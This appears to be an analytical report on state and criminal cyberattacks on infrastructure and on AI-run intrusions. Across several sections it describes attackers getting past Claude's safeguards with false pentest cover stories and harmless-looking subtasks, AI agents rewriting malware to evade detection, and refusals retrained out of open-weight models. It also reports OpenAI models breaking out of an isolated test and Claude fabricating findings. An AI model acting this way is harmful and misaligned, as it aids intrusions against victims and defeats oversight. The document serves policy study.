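On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. At many of the farms, the attackers used factory-set passwords to log in to controllers, then loaded corrupted software that made the controllers restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a wiper, a program that destroys data. Timestamps in the wiper suggest that the attackers rebuilt it twice that day.

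The attackers had more success at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that both sites used to communicate with the grid operator. They stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The staff restored both quickly, and no customer lost heat or power. At first the staff blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance that day, so without the other attacks this one might have been taken for a mistake.

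Investigators agreed that the attackers were Russian but disagreed about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers largely matched those of Static Tundra, a group linked to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). ESET identified that group as Sandworm, according to *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid* (Miller, 2026). CERT Polska found some resemblance to Sandworm's tools, but not enough to determine whether Sandworm took part.

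Governments were more definite. In January Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that "everything indicates" that groups directly linked to the Russian services were responsible, according to the Polish government. In July 2026 Britain and the EU's members named Centre 16 without qualification. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said in *Cyber / Russia* that the centre had carried out "disruptive sabotage operations" against Polish heat and power plants. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, replied that Russia had nothing to do with it and that Europe never has any proof, according to RIA Novosti's *В Кремле ответили на обвинения Европы в причастности России к кибератакам* (2026). His second claim is wrong, because CERT Polska had published the server addresses and made malware samples available months earlier, though this evidence does not show who gave the order.

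Britain seems to have overstated the danger. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska gave a similar figure, but for customers who get heat from the larger plant. It also found that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

This is the only one of the four cases with published evidence that AI was used. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written much of the wiper used against the manufacturer, partly because the code contained nonsensical comments. The model may not have helped much, since the wiper's method of overwriting files was apparently meant to save time but was slower than overwriting them completely. But investigators could not use the script for attribution because it had no distinctive features,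 a problem Murphy and Stone had feared AI-written tools would cause.

Static Tundra was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before. Between March and July, someone had stolen passwords and studied the control systems of the larger plant. CERT Polska thought the pattern suggested the same intruder but could not confirm it. Engineers who found the intruder in July would have seen what looked like espionage.

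Poland was not at war with Russia, so Russia could not have defended the attack as an act of war, and even the UN norm would cover it. By denying the attack, Russia avoids justifying it. Under a strict rule that outsiders could enforce, Russia would lose a way to hurt Ukraine's supporters without firing on a NATO member.

### Caracas, January 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas on 3 January 2026. Trump said afterwards that "the lights of Caracas were largely turned off due to a certain expertise". Former officials and security experts saw signs of a military cyber operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). Many news reports treated hacking as the cause of the blackout.

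Public evidence is stronger for bullets and bombs than for a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos and photographs of at least three damaged substations, with large bullet holes, oil leaks and fires. The engineers and military experts it interviewed agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages. Venezuela's government blamed missiles, while Trump later credited a device he called a "discombobulator".

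The number of people who lost power is unknown. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate, said her team in the country never saw a widespread blackout. Power came back within minutes in very few places and after a couple of hours elsewhere. Outages lasting minutes would suggest hacking, since an operator can close a breaker again, while those lasting hours fit physical damage better.

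The United States has admitted to a cyber operation but not to causing a blackout with a cyberattack. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) told senators that Cyber Command had integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" into the raid, but did not describe the effects. Rudd also wrote that many of the command's AI pilot projects were already affecting operations, but did not connect any of them to Venezuela. No public evidence shows that the United States used AI in a cyberattack on Caracas.

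Hackers may have helped without cutting the power themselves. The experts who spoke to CyberScoop thought the Americans could have watched the grid for months to learn which substations mattered most, then shot at those. A rule against disruption would not prevent this. But if hackers did cut the power, the rule would deny American commanders a way to darken part of a city while troops land.

### Iran, from February 2026

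The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly acknowledged space and cyber operations against Iran, which he said had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks" and left the country unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively, as quoted in Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026).

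In his statement, Caine did not say how many networks went down, for how long, or whether Iranian civilians also used them. An army's radar network is an ordinary military target, but a telephone network may carry both generals' orders and calls for ambulances. The hackers' contribution is also hard to separate from that of the bombers, which were attacking at the same time. AI is not known to have been used in these cyber operations.

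This openness is fairly new. The United States first publicly acknowledged using offensive cyber capabilities in 2016, against the Islamic State group's propaganda. By January 2026, General Hartman, a senior Cyber Command officer, was saying that the military treated a cyber capability "just like we would a kinetic capability", meaning a physical weapon (GovExec, 2026). Rudd later called the Venezuela and Iran operations "prime examples" of combining cyber operations with the rest of the armed forces, Nextgov reported. Commanders who plan this way would find a ban much harder to accept than they would have when spies did the hacking.

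### When a power station is a lawful target

Governments defend wartime attacks on infrastructure by citing the legal definition of a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. A power station that supplies both a radar site and a hospital can qualify, though the attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. In 1999 NATO dropped graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines, on Serbia's grid and said it was hitting the Serbian army's command system.

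The United States could make the same argument about Caracas and Iran, although whether individual targets were legal is a separate question from whether it had a right to use force at all. Russia would have trouble making the argument about Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, because it denied being a party to the fighting in the east of the country and could not claim a military target without admitting that it was at war.

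Critics reply that planners underestimate what a blackout does to civilians. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack for Venezuela's huge blackout in 2019, though most experts blamed a neglected grid. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports of 26 deaths, six of them children, as hospitals struggled to keep equipment running. In 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's grid. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive, even where a power facility was a military objective.

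The same test would apply to hackers who caused the same blackout, but only if their operation counts as an "attack" in the legal sense. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the experts who drafted the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, disagreed about whether loss of function without physical damage is enough. France and the Red Cross say that disabling a system can be an attack. Israel says that an attack must be expected to cause physical damage. Under Israel's reading, an army that opened our electricity company's breakers for six hours, expecting no injuries or physical damage, might not have to weigh the harm to civilians at all. This reading could exempt more operations than the definition of a military objective does.

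Attackers also have to predict where the harm will end, and nobody can properly weigh the harm from a program that spreads by itself to networks its makers have never seen. In June 2017, a program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. Nayak and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. Western governments blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Russia denied responsibility, and some of the victims were Russian. The operations against power grids were more contained because the attackers had chosen particular companies and equipment.

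One argument for keeping the option of cyberattacks on civilian systems is humanitarian. Mark Montgomery, a retired American admiral, told CyberScoop that a cyberattack is reversible and therefore temporary, while a bombed transformer can take months to replace. If a ban led armies to bomb substations they would otherwise have hacked, civilians would be worse off.

In Caracas, though, attackers shot up the substations whether or not anyone had hacked them, and in Poland they corrupted controllers and changed passwords to slow repairs. The argument also doesn't justify attacks in peacetime, when the usual alternative to hacking a power plant is leaving it alone.

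Ukraine would also have to give something up. Two days after Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. Its channel on the messaging app Telegram reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) lists Russian banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services among the IT Army's targets. The volunteers mostly flooded websites with traffic, which does far less harm than a blackout, but an online pharmacy does not obviously contribute to military action.

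### What governments publish about offence

The White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* on 6 March 2026, in the first week of the war on Iran. The seven-page document sets out six priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026). One is to secure America's own critical infrastructure, but none is about restraint in American operations.

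Under the first priority of its cyber strategy, "Shape Adversary Behavior", the White House (2026) promises to use "the full suite" of the government's defensive and offensive cyber operations. It also offers companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". This could make it harder to tell private hacking from the state's, a problem that American officials complain about in Russia. In *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries*, Johnson writes that the White House also uses the strategy to praise the operators and tools used against Iran and Venezuela as the best in the world.

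The strategy names no adversary, which CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* calls odd after more than a decade of Chinese hacking. CSIS suggests the administration may have wanted to avoid trouble before Trump's meetings with Xi.

Two months later the administration added offensive cyber operations to its counterterrorism strategy too. The strategy proposes cyber and covert action against states that help foreign terrorist organisations, and continued operations against groups backed by Iran, according to Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026). Governments agree most easily about the danger from terrorists, and here the administration uses that danger to justify hacking other governments.

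Britain describes its operations more modestly. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the National Cyber Force, which carries out British offensive operations, promised to be "accountable, precise and calibrated". It aims mainly to influence what adversaries believe and do, for example by making them doubt their own technology. France published parts of its offensive doctrine in 2019. The doctrine allows the use of cyber weapons alone or in support of conventional forces, and warns that damage can spread through connected networks and systems shared by civilians and the military. Both governments commit to following international law, but the law still allows an attack on a power station that qualifies as a military objective.

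### Do these attacks achieve much?

If cyberattacks on infrastructure rarely work, governments would lose little by giving them up. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist then at ETH Zurich, argued that hackers face a trade-off because they have to turn someone else's system against its owner without being discovered too soon. If they prepare faster, do more damage or keep more control over the effects, they usually lose some of the other two. He examined five major disruptive operations against Ukraine and found that this trade-off had limited the strategic value of all of them.

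The power cuts fit his argument well. The attackers spent months preparing the 2015 attack, and the outage lasted a few hours. In 2016 they attempted a more destructive attack, made a mistake in the code, and caused an even shorter outage. NotPetya was more intense, but they lost control of it. None of these attacks persuaded Ukraine to change its policy towards Russia.

The attacks in Poland also fit this pattern. At the smaller heating plant, the attackers took only 11 days to get from their first scans to stopping a turbine, but the staff soon had it running again. At the larger plant, someone had been collecting information since the spring, yet ordinary security software still stopped the wiper. But the attackers also hit about 30 farms in one day with partly automated tools, and succeeded at many because of default passwords. With better code and a little more luck, they might have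 done more damage.

The operations in Caracas and Iran are harder to judge, because the hackers were supporting an armed attack. Maschmeyer's argument is most convincing when hacking is a substitute for force. An army that is already bombing may need only ten minutes of confusion, so it matters little if the enemy then discovers the intrusion. Hurel notes that Sandworm timed power disruptions to coincide with Russian missile strikes in 2022. She also argues that bombing infrastructure gives commanders more certainty than hacking it, and that even a cyber blackout in Caracas would not explain the raid's success, which depended on disabling air defences. The best evidence that such hacking works is Caine's account of Iran, but he was describing his own side's success in the first days of a war.

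The public record may also make hacking look less useful than it is. Maschmeyer could study only the operations that came to light. People notice when data-wiping malware fails, but a government has good reason to hide an operation that worked and could work again.

AI could ease the trade-off. Nayak and colleagues point out that Maschmeyer and other scholars of cyber conflict assume that a person directs each action. AI agents could shorten the months of preparation, but it is less clear that they would improve control, since they may exceed their instructions. The slow wiper in Poland shows that AI does not automatically make an attack better, but it was written by a model from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. A government that gave up such attacks now could not estimate their future value, and its rivals might secretly keep theirs.

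## AI-run intrusions by states and by criminals

A language model probably wrote much of one wiper used in Poland, but people seem to have run that attack themselves. Since 2025, investigators have described intrusions in which AI agents did most of the attacker's work. Both spies and criminals ran such intrusions, and they used such similar methods that it is hard to tell from the methods alone who was responsible.

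### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected someone using its AI model, Claude, to break into other organisations. Its report two months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), described an operation against about 30 targets in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

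The attackers used Claude Code, a version of the model that can write and run software, together with security-testing tools that anyone can download. They claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. They divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and, where it got in, sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours getting into a system, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. At that rate, one officer could supervise break-ins at our electricity company and a dozen others in a working day.

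The percentage measures effort, and Anthropic inferred it from the number and speed of the requests. People did a small share of the work, but that share included most of the important decisions.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

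A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that he was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. Some security researchers were sceptical because Anthropic had published few details that others could check. It named no victims and, unlike the governments that reported on Salt Typhoon, listed no servers or malicious files that other companies could look for in their own records. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away many of its models, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare governments into regulating such models out of existence. Anthropic also first said that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

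The criticism weakens the attribution more than the account of what the AI did. Anthropic runs Claude, so it could see what the attackers typed and how the model responded, and other investigators have since described similar attacks. But Anthropic did not explain in its report why it blamed the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and thought the novelty lay in the coordination and volume of the work. Many other groups could have put the same tools together, so the tools don't help outsiders identify the attackers.

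Anthropic called the campaign espionage. It also found signs that the hackers passed their continuing access to other teams after getting the intelligence they wanted. Those teams may only have continued spying, but pre-positioning starts with the same kind of access.

### Criminals with the same methods

Three months before that report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data for ransom. The campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them. He or she used Claude to help break in and choose what to steal, to work out from financial records how much each victim could pay, and to write the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.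 Anthropic did not say how many victims paid. It concluded that one person with AI could now have the same effect as a whole criminal team.

This criminal told Claude much the same story as the spies did, that the work was authorised security testing. Some of the stolen data would also have interested a spy. One victim was a defence contractor, and the data included documents covered by American arms export controls, along with patient records and bank details. An investigator who saw only the theft might reasonably have suspected a foreign government, but the ransom note made it clear that this was a criminal. However, the criminal directed the work more closely than the spies did in the autumn.

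The breach of several Mexican government agencies, which began in December 2025, is harder to classify. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the attacker used Claude for about a month. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that found the breach, said the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. It listed the water utility in Monterrey among the victims, along with the national electoral institute and the state government of Jalisco, but the latter two said they had found no breach. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and Gambit did not connect the attack to a foreign government. It was probably the work of criminals, but tax records are useful to intelligence services as well as fraudsters, because they can show who is in debt.

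Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the methods used in the Chinese case had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. One attacker was an espionage group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which took time and money to replace. If agents can replace the tools automatically, most of the burden falls on the defender.

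Anthropic also found criminals whom it suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They broke into one software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic did not confirm this. If this was true, a gang seeking ransom had gained some control over household electricity, a threat that governments mainly associate with each other's armies.

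The Russian group stole more than 300,000 national identity records, which a criminal could have sold, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

### Taiwan, July 2026

In August 2026 Taiwan confirmed that hackers abroad had used AI agents to attack its government in July. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and copied 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), which relies on the Israeli AI company Dream. Just Security adds that the attack then extended to the government's technology suppliers.

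Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believed that this was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was more cautious, saying that the hackers had "combined conventional operations with AI agents", which suggests that people did some of the hacking themselves. Bengio and colleagues had found in February that nobody had yet reported a real attack run by AI from start to finish. If Huang is right, that finding is now out of date, and even by the ministry's account the attack was close to fully automated.

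Both main sources have an interest in how the case looks. Dream, which discovered the attack, sells AI security products. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry spoke only after the Financial Times had published the story. The ministry then said that the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), which overstates their success if the hackers took 2,500 staff records.

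Many experts suspected China, and TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reported its involvement as fact. But neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm where the attack came from, although Taiwan often complains about Chinese hacking. China has an obvious motive. The tools don't identify the hackers, because they built their system from open-source agents used all over the world. Outsiders can say little more than that the choice of target and the kind of records taken look like espionage.

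### A state that steals like a criminal

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what appears to be the biggest theft of its kind. Two days later the FBI said North Korea was responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). American investigators blamed a group they call TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), which the FBI had linked to the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, the year before. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack*).

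The hackers prepared for five months, according to Binance's incident report, as summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews at a company that did not exist. The coding test he downloaded contained malware. In October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, then moved on to others.

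AI played a smaller part in this case than in the others. Much of the work was ordinary deception, and the AI tool belonged to the victim. But the case reveals a different danger, which is that a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems may also be giving access to anyone who takes over an employee's laptop. The thief may look like an ordinary customer to the model's supplier.

The theft also fits badly into the categories that governments use. The hackers wanted money, as a criminal gang would, but American officials say North Korea spends such money on its weapons programmes. Rules on state hacking mostly assume that a government wants secrets or an advantage in war, while rules on theft assume that the thief is not a government. If North Korea ordered this theft, the hackers probably broke no law that their own government would enforce. The UN norm on critical infrastructure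 may not apply either, because it deals with damage to public services, and a cryptocurrency exchange probably does not provide one.

North Korea has combined state and criminal activity in less visible ways. Anthropic's August 2025 report described North Koreans who used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, with the wages intended for the country's weapons programmes. Many seemed unable to do basic technical work, or even write to their colleagues, without Claude.

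The most useful response to the Binance theft was to block the stolen money, which didn't require knowing whether the thieves were state officers or criminals. The FBI published a list of the addresses holding the money and asked cryptocurrency companies to block payments from them. By 3 November, according to Binance, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, a little under half of the stolen assets.

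### What an AI company can see

Investigators usually start with the victim's computers and work back towards the attacker. An AI company can start with the attacker, because attackers who use its model have to give it instructions. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign through activity on its own systems, and over the next ten days it warned victims and worked with the authorities. No government had publicly mentioned the campaign before Anthropic did. An intelligence agency may have known and kept quiet, but several of the cases in Anthropic's reports became public only because the company had searched its own records.

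These records can hold clues that a victim never sees. In the Russian case, Anthropic could study the group's plans as well as its attacks, and found that one operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". In principle the records could also reveal intent, which the engineers at our electricity company cannot infer from a hidden login. An intruder who asks an AI agent to summarise the grid plans may be a spy, while one who asks which breakers would black out the most homes is more likely to be planning sabotage. But attackers can lie to a model, as most of the attackers in these cases did. Nobody has yet published evidence of this kind about Volt Typhoon or any other case of suspected pre-positioning.

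An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, and Anthropic has published more about such attacks than most of its competitors, so Claude's prominence in these cases doesn't show that attackers prefer it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people respond to the attacks, and its November 2025 report recommended AI, including Claude, for defence against them. A Chinese official could easily dismiss an accusation against China from an American company that offers no evidence for it.

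A very skilled attack used to suggest a state, but AI is also making that clue less reliable. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It had earlier studied 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the riskiest users were set apart by how well they coordinated AI systems, and no longer by their technical skill. CyberScoop summarised the September report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. That is true of many ordinary intrusions, but states keep other advantages. The Binance hackers spent five months on one target, and few criminals can afford to wait that long to be paid.

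The loss of this clue matters more now that a United States policy depends on telling criminals from states. In August 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a programme that lets approved private companies hack foreign cybercrime groups under government supervision. According to Just Security, a group qualifies unless it is part of a foreign government or operates wholly under one's direction. Unless American intelligence agencies can show such a connection, the group is presumed to be criminal. A contractor could therefore break into the systems of a foreign intelligence service after mistaking it for a well-equipped gang. Just Security also warns that AI agents used in these operations could do more damage than anyone intended and set off a wider confrontation.

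### A safeguard without an exemption for foreign spies

When Anthropic found the extortionist and the Chinese group, it responded to both by banning their accounts, improving its detection of similar attacks and sharing information with others. It did not need to decide whether the users were acting "without right", the phrase in the cybercrime convention that leaves room for official orders. A Chinese intelligence officer may have permission from Beijing to break into an electricity company, but that does not entitle the officer to an account with an American AI company. This safeguard therefore hinders foreign states in a way that none of the treaties does. It does not necessarily hinder the United States, whose agencies can negotiate their own terms with American companies.

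The safeguard has worked late and imperfectly. By the time Anthropic acted, the extortionist may have reached 17 organisations, and the spies had got into several of their targets. Attackers can also use someone else's account, as one criminal group in the September 2026 report did when it stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Stronger models may come with stronger controls. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, including Mythos, in the period it covered.

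Downloadable, or open-weight, models weaken the safeguard much more. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately. The maker then has no account to close and no record of the user's requests to give investigators as evidence. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the maker cannot recall the copies. An AI company could have read the instructions behind the attack on Taiwan only if the attackers had run their agents on its service.

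The best downloadable models are less capable than the best closed ones, but they can already carry out attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent these attempts.

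The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A criminal with an ordinary account would meet refusals and might lose the account, so a weaker model that never refuses could be the better tool. Running a model of that size takes a lot of expensive hardware, but an intelligence service can buy it, and a gang can rent it or settle for a smaller model. A cloud company that rents out the machines might notice an attack, but it would usually see much less than a model provider that processes each request.

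Defenders have good reasons to want downloadable models too. A hospital can examine its own systems without sending confidential data to a foreign company, and no government can cut off its access to a model it already has. Many of the attacks so far have also relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and factory-set passwords, which organisations can fix whoever the attacker is. But governments cannot rely on American AI companies alone to keep hacking tools away from criminals, because many of the strongest downloadable models come from China. Once a model's weights are public, both a Chinese ransomware gang and the National Security Agency can use them.

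## The strongest AI hacking models as a danger and a national asset

A government can restrict a model that runs only on its maker's computers, but nobody can recall one that the public can download. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest hacking model known to the public in the spring of 2026, ran only on computers its maker controlled. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. Over the next eight months the US government took a growing part in deciding who could use such models. Its officials worried about criminals using them, but the US government also breaks into foreign computers, and tools that help criminals do this are usually useful to spies too.

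### What Mythos could do

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says Mythos found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an intruder at an electricity company would need both. A person or model might find a flaw by noticing a line of code that lets too much data into a computer's memory. To exploit it, they have to work out exactly which data will crash the program or let them run commands.

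Anthropic's own researchers were most concerned about the second skill. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos could turn flaws into working parts of an attack and then combine those parts into a complete one. This ability was one of the main reasons for the limited release.

The British government's tests show how fast the models were improving. In March 2026, its cybersecurity centre reported that no public model could finish a realistic simulated attack on a company, though the best got more than halfway and a full attempt cost about £65, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. In April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed one simulated network in six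 of ten attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, imitates an industrial control system, so it is the closer of the two to the computers that open our electricity company's breakers.

The April test also found that Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

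The most careful outside review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's competing model, GPT-5.5, was about three months ahead of that trend.

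Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

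Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages at finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and more accurate ratings of how serious flaws are. It can check a suspected flaw by trying to write an exploit for it, which saves defenders a lot of staff time. But attackers need an exploit, while defenders can often fix a flaw without one, so a leap in exploit writing is good reason to be careful about who gets the model.

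### Who was let in

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The partners used Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it had done a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks with Mythos and similar models. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July.

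None of the 150 was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A think tank does not run essential services, so the refusal does not show how Anthropic would respond to a request from a Chinese hospital. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions protect themselves, but they would not even discuss it with Beijing. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who called the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

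China still benefits from some of the work. When a Glasswing partner fixes a browser used worldwide, Chinese users get the update too. They get no such help with software that only China uses, such as a Chinese company's control system for power stations. Flaws in that software are the ones American spies would most like to keep secret, because fixing them would protect hardly any Americans.

### The orders of June 2026

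In June the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for testing new models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the executive order behind it. Security agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, draw up a secret test of hacking ability. Models that score high enough count as "covered frontier models", and the government encourages their developers to let it examine them for up to 30 days before release. The test is secret because officials fear that publishing the thresholds could reveal something about American defensive and offensive cyber operations.

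CAISI has the most experience testing these models but little power. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the order took effect. CAISI still published one evaluation in July, the joint British and American test of Kimi K3.

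The administration was much blunter with Anthropic. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive requests about hacking and biology. It also had a stronger model, Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

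According to Asia Society, officials feared that foreign adversaries and non-state actors would "jailbreak" Fable, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. That fear covered criminals as well as rival states, but the rule sorted people by nationality, so it required a licence for a German hospital but not for an American fraudster. The rule may be weaker evidence of the motive than it seems, because the department was using export law, which controls what foreigners receive. The continued limit on Mythos 5 is stronger evidence, because it excluded even foreign defenders whom the US government could have vetted.

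Limits on customers also don't prevent accidents at the AI companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another company. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from this sort of poor containment.

### What the agencies do with the models

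The public knows much more about how American agencies test these models than about how they use them. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has checked Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than was publicly known and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime but did not name the models.

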